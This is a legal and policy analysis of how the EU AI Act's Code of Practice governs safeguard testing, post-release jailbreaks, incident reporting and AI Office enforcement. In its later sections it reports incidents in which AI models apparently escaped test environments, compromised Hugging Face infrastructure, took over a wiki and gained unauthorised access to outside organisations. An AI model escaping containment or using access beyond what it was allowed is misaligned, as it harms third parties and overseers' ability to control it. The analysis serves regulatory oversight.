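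For safeguards, the extra time could matter even more than the access. An evaluator who stays for months can watch a filter fail and then check whether the company's repair holds. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for that long may become reluctant to embarrass them, and the call raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods.

### How a weak safeguard can pass from one model to the next

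Under the exemption for similar models in Appendix 2, the provider compares its new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, and must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

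The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference, in safeguards or anything else, that would foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

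The provider also has to leave a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison.

If a model qualifies, its provider doesn't need outside evaluators before release or have to give them free access afterwards. The provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, and if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can skip the six-monthly updates. It must still run its own evaluations and meet Measure 5.1. The exemption makes sense for a cheaper version of a thoroughly tested model, because a second round of outside testing might add little.

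The comparison detects only differences between the two models, so it misses any weakness they share. Suppose a provider released a model in the spring of 2025 with a filter that nobody had tested to the standard of Appendix 3. A year later, it releases a cheaper model with the same scores and the same filter. The new model qualifies because nothing has become worse, and no outside evaluator has to attack the filter. After the provider's own full assessment, this second model can serve as the reference for a third. Small gains can also add up along such a chain, since ten successive increases of 2% raise a score by 22%. The benchmarks measure what the models can do, so they don't show whether attackers have improved in the meantime.

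Several rules limit the harm this exemption can do. The provider's own tests must still cover the filter, and the provider must explain in its Model Report why it can use the exemption. If anyone finds a serious jailbreak, the provider has reasonable grounds to doubt both models. When a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped. This grace period covers only that work, and Measure 4.2 still bars the provider from proceeding with a model if it no longer finds the risk acceptable.

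A company's most capable new model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because it usually outscores all earlier models. The exemption matters more for smaller and cheaper models, which may have many more users.

### What the AI Office receives

Measure 7.3 lists the evidence a provider must include in its Model Report. The most useful item for judging safeguards is a comparison of the risk with safeguards and the risk with the model fully elicited. The gap shows how much the provider relies on its safeguards, and so how thoroughly it should have tested them. If the provider describes the risk as "critical" without safeguards and "low" with them, the AI Office should expect extensive evidence from attacks on the safeguards.

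The provider must also supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, so it can't submit only the favorable ones. It must describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and the access and resources its testers had. It must also describe every safety mitigation, including how each one meets Measure 5.1 and what limitations it has.

The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These show what kind of questions the testers asked and whether the scoring was sensible, but they reveal little about rare failures. If 1% of attacks succeeded, five random samples would have only about a 5% chance of including a successful one. The Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for more samples. Even if it doesn't, the provider must include specific examples that materially affect the understanding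 of a risk, which would normally include a transcript of a successful jailbreak.

### No attack budget, success rate or stopping rule

The Code's rules are otherwise detailed, but they do not specify how many hours testers must spend attacking a safeguard, what share of attacks may succeed, or when testers may stop.

There are good reasons for leaving out a required number of testing hours and a maximum success rate for attacks. A thousand hours of attack by novices may achieve less than ten by an expert, and automated tools could make any fixed number of hours obsolete. A success rate depends on which attacks count, so a provider could meet the limit by choosing attacks that are easy to block. Any single figure would also be too strict for a weak model or too lenient for a dangerous one, whereas Appendix 3.3 lets the depth of testing grow with the stakes.

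However, providers test under commercial pressure, and a fixed minimum would protect testers from managers who want to cut testing short to meet a launch date. It would also make results easier to compare. Currently, a company that reports its filter survived 40 hours of attack and one that reports 4,000 hours can both call their testing appropriate.

The lack of a stopping rule is harder to justify. Suppose a filter has a flaw that each week of testing has a 60% chance of finding. The provider tries to repair the filter after each week in which testers find the flaw, and stops testing after the first week in which they don't. Even if every repair fails, the provider has a 92% chance of reaching such a week within five weeks. It can then truthfully report that its latest round of testing found no successful attack. The duty to report all relevant results helps, because an official who sees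 that four weeks of successful attacks came first will find the last result less convincing.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that decisions about when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive evaluation affect how safe a model is, yet nobody compels providers to disclose them as decisions. This slightly overstates the gap for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and provide them on request. But the Model Report has no heading for the decision to stop testing, and an official has to know to ask about it. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

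As a sensible middle course, the Code could let each provider set its own attack budget and stopping rule, but require it to write them down before testing and explain any departure. The provider could still fit the test to the model, but could no longer stop simply because the latest result was convenient.

### How well providers meet these demands

Outsiders can judge the testing only from what companies publish, and most systematic comparisons date from 2025. In a November 2025 snapshot, the Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation methods that eight companies reported with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described relevant methods, such as giving models tools or several attempts at a task, though OpenAI's report on GPT-5 described some methods without specifying which evaluations used them. The snapshot lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta,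 xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies may have done more than they disclosed, but the gap is striking for xAI, which has signed the Safety and Security chapter.

Even the three companies that disclose most left out a lot of information about their tests. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard with 28 criteria for reporting results on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Under the standard, developers should state, among other things, which safeguards were active during a test and how they elicited the model's capabilities. Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the spring of 2025. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an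 example question, full details of the elicitation, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

All three reports came out before the duties under Article 55 began to apply in August 2025. The Code now requires signatories to give the AI Office something close to each item the reports lacked: random samples, a description of the elicitation, and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish at most a summary with high-level descriptions, so only the AI Office can tell whether the confidential reports are better than the published ones.

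STREAM is also a limited guide to testing safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues designed it for benchmarks and caution that it is not sufficient for red teaming, in which people attack a model or its safeguards. STREAM measures how fully developers report their tests, so a badly designed test can score well if the developer describes it honestly.

More recent evidence suggests that the Code has not solved the problem of comparison. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Methods, baselines and formats differ, so officials struggle to compare providers' results. GovAI is close to the regulator it advises, as the AI Office has hired a consortium that includes GovAI and SecureBio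 to monitor how AI affects CBRN threats (SecureBio, 2026).

One of GovAI's five priorities is for providers to report evaluations of how well their safeguards against biological misuse perform and how robust they are. Measure 7.3 already covers such results in general terms, so the recommendation would mainly add detail and make the results easier to compare. Another priority is to evaluate trusted access programmes, which give vetted users abilities that a provider withholds from the public. According to GovAI, evaluations have focused on standard public products and covered these programmes less consistently. A provider may therefore have good evidence about the filter on its public chatbot but much less about the version it gives to vetted biologists, where a stolen account could do more harm. Providers could adopt many of GovAI's nine recommendations now, but some depend on new guidance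 from the AI Office or a revised Code.

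## What a provider must do when a safeguard is broken

A safeguard that was adequate at release can become inadequate a month later if somebody finds a new way past it. Commitment 5 requires signatories to keep appropriate safeguards in place "along the entire model lifecycle", so the safeguards must stay adequate after release.

### Watching for failures after release

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to carry out "appropriate" monitoring for as long as a model is on the market, to find out whether the risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Signatories must consider eleven example methods but need not use them all. Rewards for people who report weaknesses, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of public forums are among the example methods that can reveal jailbreaks. A provider that runs its own chatbot on the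 model must also monitor the model in that chatbot.

The provider must also give an "adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can use the version with the fewest safeguards to measure what the model could do after a successful jailbreak.

A provider may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, which rules out suing them or closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten others. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The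 Code gives the example of a disclosure that would materially increase the systemic risk, which would surely include publishing an unfixed jailbreak for biological weapons.

The protection may not cover a researcher who buys an ordinary subscription and breaks the filter. The Measure protects "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the provider has admitted. Interpreted by its purpose, the Measure would also cover uninvited researchers, since the provider learns just as much from them, but they could not rely on that interpretation.

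### A jailbreak three weeks after release

In the earlier example, the provider with the biology model set a limit of 5% for successful misuse and measured 0.8%, or 4% with its safety margin. One condition in its Model Report was a jailbreak that defeats both filters and stays unfixed for more than a week.

Three weeks after release, on a Monday, an outside researcher reports a prompt that gets past both filters on almost any biological question. No one is known to have been harmed.

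The provider must first find out whether the report is true. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess risks continuously and to investigate further when monitoring gives them reason to. By Wednesday, staff have confirmed that the prompt works nine times out of ten for anyone who copies it.

Next, the provider has to decide whether the risk is still acceptable. If only the researcher knows the prompt, the share of people seeking help who get it may still be about 4%. But if 2% of them obtained the prompt, that share would rise to almost 6%. Measure 4.2 requires action as soon as the provider can reasonably foresee that the risk will become unacceptable, so the provider can't wait for the prompt to appear on a forum.

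The provider must then restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". A quick repair may be enough if it also stops variations on the prompt. Otherwise, the provider could switch off biological help for everyone except vetted laboratories while it works on a better filter. It would have to withdraw the whole model only if no narrower measure worked.

Measure 4.2 sets no deadline for this step, but it allows a signatory to make a model available only if the risk is acceptable, and a provider that keeps selling access is making the model available every day. The duty to act on foreseeable risks also depends on what the provider has reason to expect, whether or not it has made a new decision. A provider could argue that its pre-release decision that the risk was acceptable stands until it makes a new one, and the words "determined to be acceptable" give that argument some support. But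 that reading would let a company keep selling for longer by deciding slowly.

Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its Model Report, based on a new full risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Measure's first example of such grounds is that a condition in the provider's own Model Report has been met, as it will have been if the jailbreak is still unfixed on the Tuesday of the following week. The provider may well have had grounds on Wednesday, when it knew that the attack worked and had no fix.

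The update is due "within a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define, though two other periods in it give some guidance. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, so retesting two filters should take weeks. It also requires updates for a provider's most capable models at least every six months, even if no safeguard breaks, so a provider that waits for its next six-monthly update has in effect ignored the jailbreak. The AI Office must get access within five business days of a "confirmed" update, meaning one the company has approved internally. A slow approval process therefore delays the Office's access too.

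The provider can deploy the repair before it finishes the paperwork. Measure 7.6 requires a provider to finish its assessment before releasing a deliberate change to the model only if that change triggers the Model Report update. Here the jailbreak triggered the update, and a stronger filter gives no reason to doubt the case for release. If retraining materially changed the model's capabilities, the provider would have to finish the assessment before releasing the retrained model.

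Finally, the provider has to reassess its Framework. Measure 1.3 requires an assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy. The Measure lists safeguards that have become materially less effective as an example. The provider has to assess whether two filters and identity checks are still the right safeguards for tier 2 models, and whether its staff followed the Framework. It must then make any necessary update without undue delay.

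### Is the bypass itself a breach?

In its report on Commitment 8, the European Commission interprets the Code by its wording, context and purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle of reading a rule so that it has practical effect. The same methods help determine what a provider must do when a safeguard is broken.

No provision explicitly makes a bypass a breach, but there is a serious argument that it is one. Commitment 5 applies throughout the model's life, an appropriate safeguard must be suitable for its purpose, and a filter that anyone can defeat with a copied prompt is not suitable. On this view, the provider is in breach as soon as somebody finds the prompt, even if the provider could not yet know about it.

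Measures 1.3, 4.2 and 7.6 set out what a provider must do when its case for release weakens, and Measure 7.6 allows reasonable time for the update. These rules fit badly with the idea that a provider is in breach as soon as a safeguard is broken. It would also be disproportionate to penalise a company for an attack that it could not have foreseen despite proper testing.

The purpose of the rules also limits how long a provider can wait. If the lack of a deadline allowed a provider to leave a known jailbreak open for months, Measure 4.2 would have little practical effect. The best reading is that a bypass triggers duties, and that a provider is in breach if it carries on after the justification has failed, even if nobody is hurt. A provider that restricts biological help on Wednesday complies, but one that confirms the attack on Wednesday, has no repair and leaves access open for another month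 is in breach. It is harder to say whether a provider that takes four or five days to act is in breach.

A bypass can also reveal an earlier breach. If the prompt had been on a public forum for months before release and the testers never tried it, the provider probably failed to test its safeguards as Appendix 3.3 requires. If the researcher's message went unread for two months because nobody was responsible for such reports, the monitoring was inadequate. In all these cases, the legal breach would be of Article 55, not of the Code, which is voluntary.

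### If the provider had allowed for the bypass

Suppose instead that the jailbreak takes some skill to use, and new tests suggest that 3% of people get through. The provider had allowed for 4%, so it seems that it may carry on as before.

However, the provider had allowed for a fivefold increase, based on how its last filters performed over six months. The share has now almost quadrupled in three weeks. The provider should doubt its forecast and ask how much further the share could rise, because an increase from 3% to just over 5% would make the risk unacceptable. If the jailbreak remains unfixed for more than a week, the condition in the Model Report is also met. The provider then has to reassess the risk and update the report, though it may conclude that the risk is still acceptable.

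A provider can't claim afterwards that it had foreseen every jailbreak, because an official can check in the Model Report what the provider had allowed for. A general statement that jailbreaks may occur would not support the claim.

### If people can download the model

A provider that has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. It can stop offering the download, change the licence for future users and restrict any version it hosts. It could also offer a new filter to businesses that run the model. It must still monitor the model and update its Model Report, so the AI Office would at least learn of the problem.

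These steps may not make the risk acceptable again. The provider therefore has to determine before release whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people deactivating the safeguards in copies it can no longer control. If its justification relied on trained refusals that users could easily remove, it was already unsound before the researcher's prompt exposed the problem. If its justification was that the model knows too little to help with a weapon, the prompt may unlock nothing dangerous and the justification may still hold.

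### If an attack follows

Suppose the provider of the hosted model leaves the jailbreak open, and four weeks later someone uses the model's answers to make a toxin that kills one person. Commitment 9 then requires the provider to file a serious incident report. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
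| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report. If the police tell the provider on 1 July that the poisoner used its model, the first report is due by 11 July.

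The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the provider's response. It need not include the root cause analysis, which must describe "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", but the jailbreak would probably appear in it anyway as part of the chain of events. The provider sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and adds the analysis to one of these once it is available. An incident counts as resolved only when the provider has taken corrective measures, including measures to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, so the updates continue while the jailbreak remains unfixed.

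According to recital (j), reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice. A report on the poisoning would show when the provider learned of the jailbreak and what it did next, and those facts determine whether it was in breach. A provider that had promptly blocked the jailbreak would not be in breach merely because a skilled attacker later found another.

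The attack also casts doubt on the provider's risk estimate. The provider expected about one attack a century, which would put the chance of an attack in the first two months at about 1 in 600.

### Bypasses that nobody has to report

In the original case, where nobody was harmed, the provider has no express duty to report the jailbreak as an incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers only events that lead to death or other listed harms. The AI Office may learn of the jailbreak from an updated Model Report. But if the provider repairs the filter in three days and decides that its justification still holds, the Office may not learn of the jailbreak for months.

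*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that "did or could have caused harm". The Code has a similar concept, the "near miss", but uses it only as a reason to reassess risks and as supporting data in reports on actual incidents. Requiring a report on every jailbreak would overwhelm the Office, because users try them constantly. A duty to report only general jailbreaks of safeguards on which the release decision depends would produce far fewer and more useful reports.

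Even incidents that affect outsiders can be hard to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. A jailbreak that a researcher reports responsibly is further from the reporting threshold because it has no victim.

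OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. It also filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, though the Commission would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, RubyGems. It adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) doesn't settle this, because it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55.

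The duty to report incidents may not apply before a model is released. The think tank cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research and testing before a model is placed on the market. But the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. If a provider's own testers found the biology jailbreak a week before launch, the provider might have no incident to report, but it would still have to include the result in its Model Report.

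When a provider does report an incident, it also investigates the causes itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. After the poisoning, the main account of how the safeguards failed could therefore come from the company that had not fixed the jailbreak.

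## What the AI Office can examine, decide and order

The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, so it does not have to accept a company's own account of how a safeguard failed. The Commission can then ask for stronger safeguards, have the model withdrawn or fine the provider. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, and it entrusts this work to the Office. The Act uses both names, but under Article 3(47) a reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

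### Two judgements about adequacy

On 1 August 2025, the Commission published an opinion that the Code of Practice meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Board made a separate assessment. Both addressed whether the code covers the duties in those two articles, which is the question in Article 56(6), and neither examined any company's model.

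To decide whether a provider's safeguards are good enough under Article 55(1)(b), the AI Office has to examine the model, the safeguards and the evidence. The 2025 opinion lets a provider use the Code to make its case, but does not prove that the provider's filter works.

The opinion can also be revised. The current wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, requires the Commission to evaluate regularly whether codes achieve their objectives. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code says a review will take place at least every two years. If the Office finds a code inadequate, Article 56(9) lets the Commission set common rules by implementing act, which could include the numerical limits that the Code lacks. But that provision begins with a deadline of 2 August 2025, so it is unclear whether a negative finding years later would still trigger it.

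### What signing does

The *Code of Practice* (2025) states in its opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The objectives in the Future of Life Institute's copy also include enabling the AI Office to assess providers that rely on the Code. Signatories therefore have a recognised way to argue that they comply, but the Office may still reject the argument.

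Article 55(2) grants a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a provider complies with the law, only to providers that follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that follows the Code still has to show that it complies, whereas with a presumption the Office would have to show that the provider falls short. Article 53(4) draws the same distinction between standards and the Code for the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a presumption of conformity.

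Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission says that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that their openness earns them more trust. It also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they could not implement every commitment immediately after signing.

A provider that has not signed the Code must show compliance by other means. According to the FAQ, it is expected to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. If such a company has no safety margin for jailbreaks found after release, it will have to explain what it uses instead.

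Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, but withdrawing would not end a dispute about weak safeguards. Article 55 would still apply, and the company would have to defend the same safeguards by other means.

### No approval before release

A provider does not need permission to release a model, unlike a drug company, which can't sell a medicine in the EU until a regulator has authorised it. The provider notifies the Commission, sends its Model Report and goes ahead. If the Office does not respond, that doesn't mean it has found the safeguards adequate.

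The Commission can try to stop a release in an emergency. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 5(3) of the regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. If a whistleblower revealed three days before a launch that testers had broken a biology model's filters and managers had hidden the result, the Commission could use this power before opening formal proceedings.

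The Commission has not yet issued such an order, and it is unclear whether one would survive a provider's challenge in court. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act don't mention interim measures. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, which may not include a power to block a product. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that the regulation only settles the timing.

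### Requests for information

The European Commission's AI Act Explorer gives the current wording of the four main powers on its pages *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

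This power goes well beyond the Model Report. In the earlier biology model example, the Office could ask where the 5% limit on successful misuse came from, why the provider assumed that 200 people a year would seriously seek help with a weapon, and how many rounds of testing found successful attacks before the last round found none.

Companies must answer formal requests. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

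### The Office's own tests

Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on either of two grounds. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel. On the second ground, the Office could test a filter without having to show that the provider's documents were inadequate.

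The Act mentions access through an API (the interface through which programs use a model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may also ask for access to the model's parameters and the infrastructure that runs it, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, such as a cap on requests that would stop testers from running thousands of attacks.

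With such access, the Office could repeat the provider's comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. It could also find out whether the provider's testers had underestimated what the model can do, which would be less clear from a jailbreak of the public version.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a provider could read the Office's attacks and block those prompts before the Office finished. However, monitoring is also a safeguard, and a provider that can't see the attacks can't respond to them, so the product's safeguards will look weaker than they are. The Office may therefore need two tests, one with logging off and one in which testers pose as ordinary customers.

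The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, which matters because only a few organisations know how to attack a frontier model's biological safeguards, and some of them, such as SecureBio, also test models for the companies. Providers can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

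### Mitigation, restriction and recall

Once it has information or test results, the Commission can request measures under Article 93 "where necessary and appropriate". Its three options are to have the provider:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement mitigations, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
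- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The option on compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation that raises a serious concern before it can ask a provider to improve a weak filter, even if documents already show the weakness.

The option to restrict or recall a model has no such condition, although it is much harsher. Read literally, Article 93 would let the Commission take a model off the market without an evaluation, but would require one before the Commission could ask for a better filter. The principle of proportionality should prevent most absurd results. If a better filter would solve the problem, the Commission could hardly justify a recall. It could instead restrict just the dangerous part of the service until the provider has improved the filter. A recital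 to the Act, which Springlex reproduces, presents both mitigation requests and recalls as ways to enforce providers' obligations, which supports a broad reading of the Commission's powers.

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. The provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If the provider then breaks them, the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen the proceedings.

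### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in breaching the Act, failing to answer a request or giving a misleading answer, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, or refusing access for an evaluation. Breaking the Code is not itself a ground for a fine, but the Code helps to show what a signatory that infringed Article 55 should have done. A provider that tested its filter thoroughly and then suffered an attack nobody had thought of would probably not have been negligent.

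When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The Article does not specify whether those commitments raise or lower the fine. They may well reduce it for a company that tried to keep them, but one that knowingly broke them could face a larger fine.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and a small number of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a new information request, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed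 ten years, not counting time in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Can the Office replace a provider's criteria?

Some disagreements between the Office and a provider don't raise this question. If independent experts attack the biology model and 12% of them get through, the safeguards fail the provider's own limit of 5%. If the Office shows that 600 people a year seriously look for such help, not the 200 the provider assumed, the provider's reasoning rests on a wrong number and it has to redo its estimate.

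The hard case is a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, when the Office accepts every figure and neither side has made a mistake of fact or logic. The provider expects one attack a century at its 5% limit and considers that acceptable. The Office thinks society should tolerate at most one attack in 1,000 years, which would mean a limit of 0.5%.

The European Commission's report on Commitment 8 is about responsibilities inside companies, but its method of interpreting text by wording, context and purpose can also be applied to Commitment 4.

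There is a good textual case that the Office may reject a provider's criteria only if they are poorly reasoned. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define and justify the criteria, and nothing in Commitment 4 lets the Office set its own. The context also supports this reading. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated" concern before it can ask for mitigations, which suggests that disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable is not enough. A fine requires intention or negligence, and a provider can hardly be negligent for missing a limit that nobody had published. Proportionality also favours restraint if the provider's limit and the Office's are both defensible.

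The case for a deeper review starts from Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and does not make their own criteria the measure of success. Since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, meeting a signatory's own criteria can't be conclusive either. Article 55(2) also requires the Commission to assess whether a non-signatory's alternative means of compliance are adequate, so it needs some standard of its own. It would be strange if a company could avoid that standard by signing a voluntary code.

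Article 93 also supports this argument, because it lets the Commission request mitigations over concern about a systemic risk, without having to find a flaw in the provider's reasoning. Recital (i) of the Code strengthens the argument by calling for a purposive interpretation. If a provider could answer every alarming test result by pointing to a lenient limit, the Office's power to run evaluations would have little practical effect. But recital (i) guides only the reading of the Code, so it can't enlarge powers that come from the Act.

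On the most convincing reading, the AI Office can't write a new limit into a provider's Framework, but it can decide that the remaining risk is too high even if the Framework permits it. To request mitigations, the Office needs an evaluation and solid reasons for its concern. To impose a fine, it must also show fault, which will be difficult if a careful company could have chosen the same limit. A provider that accepted one attack a year would find its limit much harder to defend than one that accepted one a century.

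The courts would probably allow the Commission some discretion. In *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger judgment, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion in complex economic assessments. But it said courts must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. If judges treat AI risk similarly, the Commission could win a dispute over a well-documented danger but would struggle to defend a number it had chosen without supporting evidence.

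The Office has two easier ways to introduce a limit. It can publish guidance on the Act, which signatories have to follow and which would give every provider advance notice. Or a provider under pressure can offer a stricter limit in a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make it binding. The first enforceable figure may come from such an offer, since both sides would avoid a court case, but it would bind only that provider.

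### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents model providers recalls that the Office had been very cooperative before these requests.

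Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the companies that received the questions. The Commission did not send them to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright.

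The best-known inquiries concern OpenAI, over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic, over one of its models gaining unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

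In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

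On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

In these cases the models acted by themselves, and nobody had jailbroken them to attack Hugging Face or the other organisations. The Commission has not yet ruled on whether any provider's safeguards against human misuse are adequate, and neither case would require it to. The August questions on monitoring and outside evaluation are more relevant to those safeguards, since a provider relies on both to discover misuse, but they are only questions so far.

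### Are unreleased models covered?

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the two incidents, because both happened during testing. Article 3(63), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Zhang Ying details this argument in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Together with the Act's definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", the exclusion seems to leave a model outside the rules until its release, however dangerous it is. Zhang sees this as a structural gap and expects lawmakers to create a category of "quasi-providers", with duties that begin during training.

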